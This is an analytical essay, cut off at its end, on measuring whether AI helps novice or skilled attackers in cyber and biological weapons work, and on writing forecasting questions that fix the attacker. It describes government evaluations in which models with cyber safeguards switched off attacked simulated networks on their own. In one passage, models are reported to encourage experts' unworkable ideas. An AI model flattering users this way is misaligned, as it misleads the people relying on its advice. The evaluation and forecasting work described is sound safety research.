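Cyber tests seem to link AI to human skill more directly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, grades cyber tasks as technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner or expert. It says an apprentice task corresponds to less than a year of experience and an expert task typically to ten years or more. AI models reached apprentice level in 2023 and began completing expert tasks in 2025.

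The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert tasks in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a later comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 71.4% and Mythos Preview had one of 68.6%. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, both models also succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of the institute's narrower test sets. Scores can't distinguish between models that pass nearly every task.

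A grade describes how much experience a person would need to do the task without AI, not who will use the AI. When a model passes an expert task, novices might gain most, because they get skills that take a decade to learn, or experts might, because only they know which task to set and can tell whether the result works. The score is the same in both cases, so "AI reaches expert level" can't settle a question about either novices or experts.

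The institute's staff who run the tests aren't typical attackers either. They choose the target, give the model access to the network and pay for long attempts. Also, how hard a task is for humans only partly predicts how hard it is for an AI. Mythos Preview failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment because it got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the specialised part.

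Simulations of a full attack show more about the operator's role, because the model has to link many steps together. Mythos Preview completed three of ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a small company's network, which the AI Security Institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder simulation, in which the network had stronger security and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had solved it without human help. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

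Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. At that price, a novice could pay for a run almost as easily as a government could. Technical skill would matter less too, since the model needed no help once it had started. But the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A novice using the public version would face the safeguards and perhaps a security team. The result suggests that access to a model without cyber safeguards may come to distinguish attackers more than skill does, at least against undefended networks.

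### Can a resolver infer the attacker from the attack?

Before AI could write good malware, a polished attack was fair evidence of a skilled attacker. AI could reverse that inference, as the invented numbers below illustrate. Of 1,000 attacks, skilled people carry out 100 and unskilled people carry out 900.

| | Polished attacks by skilled people | Polished attacks by unskilled people | Chance that a polished attack came from a skilled person |
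|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 85% |
| With AI | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 25% |

A resolver who kept using the old rule would attribute most polished attacks to the wrong people. If the question was about novices, the resolver would miss the cases that should have made the answer yes. Assuming that signs of AI mean a novice would be no better, because the suspected Russian operators used AI at every stage of their work.

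The resolver can't simply update the rule, because that requires estimating how often unskilled people with AI produce polished attacks (20% in the example). That rate is close to what a question about uplift for novices is meant to measure. A resolver who believes that AI helps novices a lot will attribute more attacks to them and count those attacks as evidence of uplift, while a sceptic will attribute the same attacks to professionals and find no uplift.

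To avoid this circular reasoning, the resolver needs evidence about the person other than the quality of the attack. Anthropic had some such evidence, including the Chinese students' course of study and one student's job interviews. A victim would be unlikely to learn such things from its own computers. An arrest or trial might reveal them, but often years later and perhaps after a question's deadline.

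Developers' records will also miss anyone who runs a downloaded model. The AI Security Institute found that, across 70 cyber tasks, the downloadable GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every skill grade as the best models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind. In 2025, the gap between downloadable models and the best models was six to ten months. An attacker willing to wait a few months can therefore get similar abilities, at least on short tasks, without leaving a record with any developer.

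### Do skilled operators still gain most?

The NCSC has long expected AI to help some attackers more than others. In a 2025 assessment of the threat up to 2027, it judged that only "highly capable state actors" would have the resources to build their own AI models for attacks, while most others would use off-the-shelf models, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. It also expected attackers with the skill to adapt AI to find and exploit more flaws unknown to defenders, according to Intertek's summary. AI would mostly help less sophisticated attackers exploit known flaws in outdated systems.

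Anthropic's records partly support this. The only account described as reaching the maximum risk score of 100 belonged to a state-sponsored group that the company disrupted in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, but several low-risk users used at least as many. According to Guru and colleagues, the group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the AI carry out one stage of an attack after another without waiting for instructions. Building that software took skill, though perhaps not the kind that shows up in a list of hacking techniques.

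The Chinese students complicate the NCSC's forecast because they used an off-the-shelf model to find more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a month. But they had security training, so they may be an example of skilled people gaining the most. The case is stronger evidence that attackers can do without building their own model than that they can do without expertise.

The advantage of better software around a model may also be short-lived, because other attackers can copy it. Several of the operations in the September report used publicly available attack software with many of the same functions as the software the state-sponsored group had built for itself. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that by 24 November 2026 the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC largely attributed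 the attackers' greater speed and lower costs to widely available attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

The agency added that none of the weaknesses in those attacks was new. This fits its earlier view that less skilled attackers would mainly gain speed and volume against poorly maintained systems. Such attackers might therefore cause a question about the number of successful attacks to resolve yes, while a question about previously unknown flaws would depend much more on trained people.

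## Why do people draw opposite conclusions from the same result?

In Active Site's laboratory trial of novices, four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without it completed the core tasks. Hardly anyone disputes these main numbers, but people disagree about whether the result should make anyone less worried. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they expected beforehand and which attackers they had in mind.

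### Three readings of the trial

Righetti, who co-wrote the trial, finds it modestly reassuring. In his essay for METR (2026), he concludes that AI currently adds less biological risk than most experts had inferred from test scores. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so it was natural to expect that such a model would help beginners do much better in a laboratory. He also values the trial because it measured how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

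In *Bio hazards* (2026), an article about AI and bioterrorism, he still warns against dismissing the fact that some novices made a virus, even a harmless one in a well-equipped laboratory. Someone who had thought that untrained people stood no chance can lower their estimate of uplift and raise their estimate of the baseline because of the same trial.

Others think the novice is the wrong attacker to study. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the virologist Gustavo Palacios compares a virus to a Swiss watch and doubts that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together. He is concerned about what experienced people might do with AI. Someone who shares that view would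 have expected the novices to fail, so the result gives them little reason to feel safer.

The trial may also have been too small to support much of a conclusion. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, notes that so many people failed in both groups that the trial lost statistical power. Hong and colleagues agree that this limits what we can learn from the result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* draws a slightly firmer conclusion, that a large effect is unlikely, and estimates that AI multiplied the average novice's chance of success by between 0.69 and 2.4.

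The strength of the evidence depends on which possibilities we compare. The table shows how probable the trial's result would be under three assumptions about the true success rates. For "no effect" and "AI doubles success", it uses the rates that best fit the data.

| Assumption | Without AI | With AI | Probability of the result, relative to no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 5.9% | 5.9% | 1 |
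| AI doubles success | 3.9% | 7.8% | About 1/2.6 |
| Median forecast before the trial | 12% | 27% | About 1/850,000 |

Anyone who was sure of the median forecast should abandon it, because it implied about 21 successes with AI and there were four. But someone who beforehand thought no effect and a doubling were equally likely should still give the doubling a 28% chance.

The AI group's lead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps can also make the result look more certain than it is. The steps come from only four tasks, and they aren't independent, because a person who gets stuck early in a task also misses its later steps. If the steps were independent coin tosses, a lead this large would occur about once in 180,000 trials. If each task is treated as a single coin toss instead, the AI group would lead in all four by luck one time in 16. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the same people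 attempted all four tasks.

### Are novices or trained people the greater concern?

In the online debate about novices and experts that followed the trial, people who worried more about experts argued that experts can use a model's abilities earlier. An experienced biologist knows what to ask, can spot a bad answer and may need help with only one part of a project, while a beginner needs help with nearly all of it. By the time AI can help a beginner through the whole process, it may have been helping experts for years. In that case, a company that waited for a novice trial to show uplift before strengthening its safeguards would act too late.

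They also pointed out that past attackers were often trained, including Aum Shinrikyo's scientists and the suspected sender of the anthrax letters. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses the scientists in Anthropic's five recent biological cases, although none of those is a known attack.

The historical record is weaker evidence than it seems. Before AI, untrained people rarely got far enough to be noticed, so the record mostly shows who was capable without AI's help. If AI changes who is capable, future attackers may have different backgrounds. Training also doesn't create intent. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

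The usual reply is that there are far more novices: the debate's figures give 1,500 Americans for every biology PhD. The counter-reply is that, for now, a small group AI can help is more important than a large group it can't help yet. Both arguments can be right, for different deadlines. Suppose AI adds 0.05 successful attacks a year by trained people starting now, and 0.5 a year by novices starting in three years. These invented rates give the following totals.

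| Years from now | Extra attacks by trained people | Extra attacks by novices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 3.5 |

The novices' total overtakes the trained people's after three years and four months. A forecaster with a two-year deadline should therefore think mainly about trained people, and one with a ten-year deadline mainly about novices. The timing argument is a good reason to test trained people first, but it doesn't show that they will carry out most of the attacks.

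The two groups also overlap more than one would expect from the debate. Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it, and how to run a whole protocol in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. A novice who persists with a long project could therefore learn the basic skills but still lack an expert's judgement, which is where a good AI model might help most.

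Some researchers focus on people between complete beginners and PhDs. Cassidy Nelson, who directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is particularly concerned about people with some expertise, according to *Bio hazards*. Both sides' arguments apply to people with biology degrees but no doctorate, because they are far more numerous than PhDs and better able than complete beginners to use a model's answers.

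### Does help for novices imply help for experts?

The claim that novice uplift is a late warning assumes that an AI able to help novices must already help experts at least as much. This is almost certainly true if "help" means how likely each person is to succeed with the AI, since an expert could do whatever a novice does with it.

An expert can end up more capable than a novice while gaining less from AI. Suppose an AI is only as useful as an excellent textbook. A novice's chance of success might rise from 0.1% to 5%, while an expert who already knows the textbook stays at 20%. A trial of experts would then show no gain, and only a trial of novices would show the added risk.

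Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, but little basic competence, because they already have most of it. They think experts from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist moving into biology might therefore gain much more than a virologist, but a question about "experts" could cover both.

The reverse inference can fail too, since an AI that doesn't help novices may still help experts. Joe Torres, a co-author of the Active Site trial, says in *Bio hazards* that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". A novice may not notice the errors, but an expert may be able to reject the bad advice and use the rest.

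Suppose a project has five steps and the model's advice on each is right 60% of the time. A novice who always follows the first answer has an 8% chance of getting all five right (0.6⁵). An expert who recognises mistakes and can ask up to three times per step has a 94% chance at each step and a 72% chance overall, if the model's errors are independent. The expert's uplift is the difference between that 72% and their chance of success without the model.

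Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why AI has sped up trained researchers in other studies but didn't clearly help the novices in their own. Transformer describes a similar pattern in Google's and Anthropic's safety exercises, where models generally made experts faster and confused novices. But when experts proposed unworkable ideas, Anthropic's models often encouraged and elaborated on them instead of suggesting alternatives.

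Experts and novices may also get stuck at different stages. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert quoted by The New York Times, says that a major problem for experienced actors is turning a virus into a weapon, not necessarily making it. If virologists attempted the Active Site tasks, most would probably succeed with or without AI. The trial would then find little uplift even if AI helped them a great deal with the work they find difficult.

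### What forecasters expected

Before the trial's results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts, with differences and ratios calculated from them. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

| | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
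|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates. The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because people who do laboratory work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. But the virologists predicted the ratio more accurately than the superforecasters did. The virologists mainly overestimated novices, with or without AI, while the superforecasters judged novices well but overestimated what AI would add. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, so the survey is only weak evidence that superforecasters predict such trials better than experts do.

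Three months later, after seeing the results, 65 of the respondents gave new forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By Parry and colleagues' own counts, 26 people lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although they write that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, and eight didn't change their forecasts.

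Many forecasts stayed the same even though the result was surprising. The outbreak question wasn't limited to novices, so a person who thought most of the risk came from states, trained scientists or careless laboratories had little reason to react to the trial. Others may have considered the models from mid-2025 out of date. The respondents also learned one another's forecasts, which may have influenced some of the changes. This could explain some of the increases, since a quarter of the original forecasts were 0.005% or lower.

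The survey also asked about possible results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the median outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, slightly more than double. If half of the novices with AI succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. A simple model can show what these answers imply about the connection between novices and attackers:

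risk = baseline risk × (1 − φ + φk)

Here k is the novices' success rate as a multiple of today's 5%, and φ is the share of the baseline risk that rises in proportion to it. The fivefold case gives 0.7 / 0.3 = 1 + 4φ, so φ is about 0.33. The tenfold case gives 1.3 / 0.3 = 1 + 9φ, so φ is about 0.37. The median answers are therefore consistent with roughly a third of the baseline risk depending on how well novices do in the laboratory. If all of it did, a fivefold uplift would have raised the risk to 1.5%.

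This doesn't mean respondents attributed a third of the risk to novices. They could have attributed less, but assumed that an AI this useful to novices would also help trained people. Or they could have attributed more, but expected many of the newly capable novices to lack materials, get caught or never try. Most respondents thought success in the trial would go along with the ability to make an influenza virus, but they saw a weaker connection with outbreaks. This suggests they expected other obstacles after the laboratory work.

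People may also react less to a real result than to a hypothetical one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched a top virology team. AI had already done so by the time the trial's forecasters were surveyed, yet their median estimate was still 0.3%. This is a reason to doubt that a real fivefold uplift would move forecasts all the way to 0.7%, although the two surveys don't directly contradict each other because they had different samples and slightly different questions.

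Few respondents expected such a result soon. After they learned the trial's outcome, their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Three-quarters of them expected 15% or less even in 2030. These forecasts may be too low. Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected, and newer models avoid several mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found. In May, *Bio hazards* reported that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in the year.

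### Four kinds of dispute

Many of these disagreements come from applying evidence about one population to another. The New York Times obtained more than a dozen worrying chatbot conversations from scientists, including the Stanford microbiologist David Relman and the MIT genetic engineer Kevin Esvelt. The article presents them alongside the view, held by dozens of experts, that AI and other recent technologies are expanding the pool of people who could cause harm. But the scientists were already in that pool, and they knew what to ask and could judge the answers, so their conversations are better evidence about trained people than about newcomers. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, objected that plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act. Researchers could settle the dispute by giving scientists and untrained people the same safe task, with and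 without AI.

Readers can also mistake an average for a maximum. Hong and colleagues write that their analysis is "likely ruling out effect sizes greater than 2.62-fold". That limit applies to the average effect on a typical task, but a reader could take it as the most that AI could do for any novice. They warn against using the results to estimate the worst case. Suppose 100 novices each have a 10% chance of success, and AI raises it to 80% for five who are unusually good at using AI and does nothing for the rest. The average chance rises only 1.35-fold, to 13.5%, but those five people become eight times as likely to succeed. Torres says Active Site is especially interested in such "AI power users". A trial could measure their uplift separately by identifying them beforehand and recruiting enough of them.

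The same label can cover participants recruited under different rules. *Bio hazards* compares "biology novices" in the computer study by Zhang and colleagues with Active Site's participants, whom it describes as having minimal experience in biology. Active Site limited their laboratory experience, but half came from biological fields. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the same two trials, calls all of Active Site's participants undergraduates, although only 81% were. It concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. That may be true, but the trials differed in their participants as well as their tasks. Having the same people do both kinds of work would show how much of the difference in results comes from the tasks.

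The same ambiguity affects real cases. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician accused of trying to extract the poison ricin for an Islamic State plot. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. A physician is a trained scientist by education but may be a novice at the relevant laboratory work. OpenAI replied that, based on public reports, he had looked for information that was already online, which is a claim about the baseline. To count the case for or against uplift in either group, a resolver would need to know what laboratory experience he had and how far he could have got without AI.

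Finally, a definition can change after people have made their forecasts. After its trial ended, Active Site lowered its threshold for successful virus production to a fifth of the original amount because of limits on the materials it had supplied. The researchers didn't yet know which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favour one group. But the trial's designers had already made predictions, and these were far too high. A lower threshold can only add successes, so the predictions would have been at least as far off under the original one. Publishing the counts under both thresholds would show how much the change mattered. Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 creates a similar problem for anyone who made a forecast under the earlier version. Applying both wordings to the same model would show whether the forecaster had misjudged the model or the new definition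 had changed the answer.

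## How can a question be written so that the attacker is fixed?

The question "Will AI give significant uplift to bioweapon attackers by 2028?" leaves the resolver to choose the attacker, the baseline, the evidence and the size of the effect. It can be split into four questions, one for each standard attacker profile, but each new question also has to state whose results or judgement can stand in for the attacker's.

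Published guidance covers most of the fields a question needs but barely covers the population. Metaculus asks question writers to define their terms, plan for borderline cases and choose a fallback in case a source stops publishing. Its *Question Approval Checklist* adds that a title shouldn't make a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. Neither document asks writers to specify whom a question is about.

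*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a template for stating a trial's result, with slots for the population and task, the AI access, the outcome, the effect and its margin of error, the baseline and the period. A good question about a trial is nearly the same sentence in the future tense. But the population in the template is the trial's participants, who aren't attackers, so filling in the template doesn't fix the attacker.

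In preliminary advice on uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to report how they defined "novice" and to describe participants' education, scientific background and experience with AI. They don't offer a standard definition.

The study by Gupta and colleagues is the most complete published example. It set a minimum and maximum level of education for participants who planned chemical, biological or radiological attacks, and gave the imagined lone attacker $7,500. Uplift counted as "material" only if AI improved a score by at least 10% of its range and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Both conditions had to hold in two cases, when people wrote a plan with AI and when they used AI to revise an earlier plan. The study had 527 participants and covered four types of weapon, of which only radiological weapons met this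 standard.

Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no relevant training because they couldn't act on a model's advice, and experts because they could already plan an attack. The first reason assumes that AI doesn't help complete beginners, but a forecaster might want to know whether it does. They also argue that including experts would inflate the measured effect, but in a randomised trial experts would be in both groups, so they would be more likely to dilute it.

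Another of the study's tests also mixes populations. It compares each plan's estimated chance of success with the record of past plots by non-state actors. Those actors included organised groups, so the threshold for a lone novice depends partly on what groups achieved. The threshold for delivering a weapon was 26% for biological weapons, based on 89 plots, and 7% for radiological weapons, based on 42. The biological plans averaged 7%, so they failed the test but would have just met the radiological threshold.

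### The novice and graduate questions

The first two rewritten questions are:

- Before 2029, will a controlled trial find that AI helps laboratory beginners working alone to complete a multi-step biology project?
- Before 2029, will a controlled trial find that AI helps biologists with doctorates to write a workable protocol for a difficult project?

Both titles describe volunteers, because a title about "attackers" would claim more than a trial could show.

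| Field | Lone novice | Trained graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Adults with at most two weeks' hands-on experience in the techniques the task needs, whatever their formal education | People with a doctorate in a life science |
| Who doesn't | Anyone who has done the task before | Anyone who has done the exact task or worked on weapons |
| Team size | One | One |
| Budget | Up to $50,000 per person, including a share of the laboratory | Up to $50,000 for the planned project, or no stated limit |
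| Time | Up to a year | Up to three months |
| Baseline | The internet, with no AI models and no help from other people | The internet, with no AI models |
| Model access | Any AI model, with safety filters on or off | Any AI model, with safety filters on or off |
| Measured outcome | Finishing every core step in a laboratory, with harmless materials | A complete written protocol in which expert graders find no critical failure |
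| Size of effect | 10 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Statistical rule | Yes if the estimate is at least 10 points and its 95% interval excludes zero. No if the whole interval is below 10 points | The same |
| Accepted sources | A public report with the entry rule and the results for each group | The same, including developers' system cards |
| Resolver | The platform's administrators | The platform's administrators |
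| Deadline | Results public by 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2028 | The same |

The first trial to meet the rule for either yes or no decides the answer. If no trial does so by the deadline, the resolver annuls the question.

The two-week limit for novices comes from Active Site. The graduate rule could be tighter, since a new PhD and a professor of 30 years both meet it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* suggests recruiting people two to five years after their doctorates. The commenter also thinks that with around 100 experts in a trial, random assignment would probably balance a wide range of ability between the groups. That would make the comparison fair, but the result would still be an average over very different people.

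The statistical rule separates evidence of little effect from a lack of evidence. If the rule defined only what counts as a yes, a tiny, inconclusive trial and a large trial that found no effect would lead to the same result.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter standard for new claims, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. If 5% of beginners succeed without AI and 15% succeed with it, a trial needs about 185 people in each group for a 90% chance of meeting the usual standard, and about 295 for the stricter one. Active Site's trial had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other. The stricter standard would prevent some false alarms, but few laboratory trials could meet it, so the model questions use the usual one.

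Some researchers would accept much smaller trials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the number of people in the AI group should be one divided by the chance that an attacker would stop using the AI after a failed attempt. If one attacker in ten would stop, the group needs about ten people. A group of that size might be enough to observe how people use AI, but it would rarely settle a forecasting question. With ten people in each group and no successes without AI, about five people with AI would have to succeed for the result to be statistically significant.

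If the true gain is exactly 10 points, even a very large trial has only about a 50% chance of producing an estimate of 10 or more. An author who wants the question to resolve yes whenever the true gain is 10 points should therefore set the threshold for the estimated gain lower, perhaps at five.

### Applying the two questions to published trials

The table ignores publication dates and treats each trial as if it had appeared while the questions were open.

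| Trial | Question | How it fits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | Novice | Fits, with a gain of −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9) | No |
| Los Alamos pilot, laboratory | Novice | An expert helped people who got stuck, and each group had five people | Not at all |
| Zhang and colleagues, test problems | Novice | No laboratory work | Not at all |
| Gupta and colleagues, biological attack plans | Novice | No laboratory work | Not at all |
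| Anthropic, virology protocols with Claude Mythos Preview | Graduate | Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the groups were too small to rule out a 10-point gain | Not at all |
| OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts | Graduate | Graders scored parts of a scenario, not a whole protocol | Not at all |

Only one of the six trials settles either question. The graduate question remains unanswered, even though Anthropic's participants match its entry rule well. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests, describes them as PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise.

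Changing one field can reverse an answer. If the novice question measured correct answers to biology problems on a computer rather than laboratory work, Zhang and colleagues' trial would count instead of Hong and colleagues'. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial gained about 12 points, so the answer would change from no to yes, provided the resolver accepted that "little or no" experience of complex experiments is close enough to the two-week limit.

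The answer also depends on how much laboratory experience the question allows. If the original question allowed no hands-on experience, Active Site's participants wouldn't qualify. The Los Alamos volunteers would qualify, but their trial is too small and they had expert help. The question would then have no answer, instead of the answer "no", even though the evidence about AI would be the same.

The entry rule can also reverse the answer to the computer version. Suppose that version also accepted attack plans, and required a college biology course but no biology degree. Most of the ten people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions came from outside science and would probably fail this rule, while Gupta and colleagues' biology participants would pass. The answer would be no by Gupta and colleagues' own criteria. Even without the new entry rule, the two studies would give different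 answers. The answer would be yes if it depended on the first study published, but no if it depended on the largest, because Gupta and colleagues had 139 participants in biology and Zhang and colleagues had 57.

The choice of outcome has a similar effect for graduates. If a question had no statistical rule and required only that scores in a trial be at least 1.5 times as high with AI, it would resolve yes on Anthropic's trial of either Claude Opus 4.5 or Mythos Preview.

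The baseline is the field readers are most likely to overlook. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by an AI developer in which a "novice threat actor" planned how to reconstruct a virus. The trial compared the developer's model with Kimi K3, another AI model, rather than with the internet. This makes sense for a developer that wants to know what its own release would add. But a model could provide a small gain over Kimi K3 and a large gain over the internet, so a question that asked only whether "a trial finds uplift" could resolve either way.

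### The group and state questions

Without trials of organised groups or states, these two questions need a written description of the attacker and a substitute for a trial.

- Before 2029, will a test find that AI can replace a senior virologist in a small team of scientists?
- Before 2029, will an expert panel judge that AI shortens a state's biological weapons development by at least a quarter?

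| Field | Organised group | State program |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | A non-state organisation with biologists but no senior virologist | A program that a government runs or funds, with specialists in every field it needs |
| Who doesn't | Lone actors, and groups with government support | Groups that only share a government's aims |
| Team size | 20 to 50 people, including three scientists on the project | 300 staff |
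| Budget | $10 million | $500 million |
| Time | Two years | Five years |
| Baseline | The same team with the internet, but no AI or senior virologist | The same program with its own staff and software, but no large language models |
| Model access | The best downloadable model, without safety filters | Any model, including stolen or retrained ones |
| Measured outcome | Scores on a safe research project by volunteer teams of three | The panel's estimates of development time |
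| Size of effect | AI supplies at least 80% of the improvement that a senior virologist would | 25% less time |
| Statistical rule | Yes if the estimate is at least 80% and its 95% interval is above 50%. No if the whole interval is below 80% | Yes if at least 8 of 12 panellists estimate a saving of 25% or more. Otherwise no |
| Accepted sources | The organisers' public report, with an analysis plan they registered beforehand | The panel's public report, with each member's estimate |
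| Resolver | The platform's administrators, who apply the reported result | The platform's administrators, who apply the reported vote |
| Deadline | Results public by 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2028 | The same |

The resolver voids the group question if no test settles it, and the state question if no panel reports. The state question measures time rather than the chance of success because a well-staffed program may already be likely to succeed.

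Naming an outside report also keeps the resolver's job manageable. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and nobody could assess a weapons program in that time. Metaculus also restricts questions that contain dangerous information or reward harmful acts, so the description of the attacker should cover people and resources, not agents or methods.

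### Replacing a specialist

In the group test, volunteer teams would work on the same safe project with AI, with a human virologist or with neither. Graders who didn't know which help each team had would score the results. The share of the virologist's contribution that AI supplies is:

share = (score with AI − score with neither) / (score with virologist − score with neither)

If teams score 40 alone, 60 with AI and 65 with a virologist, the share is 20 / 25, or 80%. The formula is misleading if the virologist hardly helps. With scores of 40 alone, 44 with AI and 42 with a virologist, the share is 200% even though neither made much difference. The organisers should therefore discard the test if the teams with a virologist don't clearly outperform the teams working alone.

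Unlike a panel, this test produces observed results, and it matches what an established group is likely to lack. But it measures only help with a short project. A virologist who joined the group for two years could also do laboratory work and train others, which an AI model could do less well. On the other hand, a virologist might call the police or refuse to help, so a real group may find it harder to recruit one than the organisers would.

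People could also dispute the choice of project. *CB Threat Models* reports that Mythos Preview couldn't tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert. A project with a well-known solution might never expose that weakness.

### Asking a panel

A panel measures what informed people believe about the attacker in the description. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, eight biosecurity experts decide what score on a test of an AI model should cause concern. They use a modified Delphi process, a structured way of reaching agreement over several rounds. The same method could assess a state program if all the experts worked from the same description of its staff, money and baseline.

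The easiest way to dispute the result is to question who was on the panel. Even if the field is evenly divided, at least eight of 12 randomly chosen experts will vote yes 19% of the time. If the organisers published the votes and how they chose the members, readers could judge how fragile the result was.

Experts can also be wrong as a group. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected AI to raise the completion rate in Active Site's trial by 15 percentage points, but the rate didn't rise. The trial exposed that error, but no trial will check a panel's judgement about a state attacker. The state question is therefore a forecast of expert opinion, and its title reflects this.

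### Relying on a developer or a government

A developer's finding reflects the company's own judgement under its own definition. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't cross CB-2, but wrote in the same system card that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Based on this card, a question on whether a developer will report significant uplift for well-resourced groups would resolve yes, while one on whether a developer will find that a model crosses CB-2 would resolve no.

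Outsiders can criticise such a finding but may not have the evidence to overturn it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* calls for independent risk assessments and new CB-2 tests. Anthropic's policy requires full outside review of a risk report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the company's threshold for automating AI research. The trust that helps oversee the company can request a review in other cases, but a finding about biological weapons might never get one.

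Government officials can base their findings on secret intelligence, but they also face political pressure. Metaculus advises against questions that depend on a person or body saying particular words, unless the words are formal or well-defined terms. One of its examples of a poor question is whether any US federal body would conclude that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Officials under pressure tend to choose vague wording, and forecasters then argue about whether it counts. Forecasters would have the same trouble with a finding that "AI has materially advanced a foreign weapons program".

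Developers' and governments' findings are more useful as evidence for the panel than as the sole basis for an answer, because the panel can compare what different bodies meant instead of having to follow one body's finding.

### How narrow should a question be?

Uplift studies are "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained", as *BioTIER* puts it, so there may never be a study that matches a narrow question. Suppose ten trials will appear before the deadline, and a question has five independent requirements, each of which a trial has a 50% chance of meeting. Each trial then has a 1 in 32 chance of meeting all five, and the chance that at least one trial does is 27%. With three requirements, it would be 74%.

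How a question handles missing studies also affects how people read the forecast. A forecaster might think a matching trial has a 27% chance of appearing and, if it appears, a 40% chance of finding uplift. If the question resolves to no when no trial matches, the forecast should be about 11%, which a reader could mistake for confidence that AI doesn't help. If the resolver instead annuls the question when no trial matches, the forecast can stay at 40%. Forecasters can estimate the chance that a matching trial will appear in a separate question.

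Dropping requirements makes a question broader, which postpones arguments about what it covers until the day of resolution. *Systematizing Epistemics*, a LessWrong post on resolving forecasts, describes a choice between writing the details in advance and stating principles, with a procedure for deciding details as they come up. It is probably best to do both. Gil notes that ambiguity does less harm when it is unlikely to matter, so a question writer can be strict about a few fields and leave the rest to a stated principle.

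Past trials can show which fields need to be strict. In the examples above, laboratory experience, the type of work and the baseline all affected the answer. A budget of $40,000 instead of $50,000 would not have changed it, so the question could let a resolver overlook a small difference in budget. This check works only for trials like those already published, and a field left loose might matter in a future trial.

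### Fallback clauses

Some trials will include people who don't fit the entry rule. A clause for them could read:

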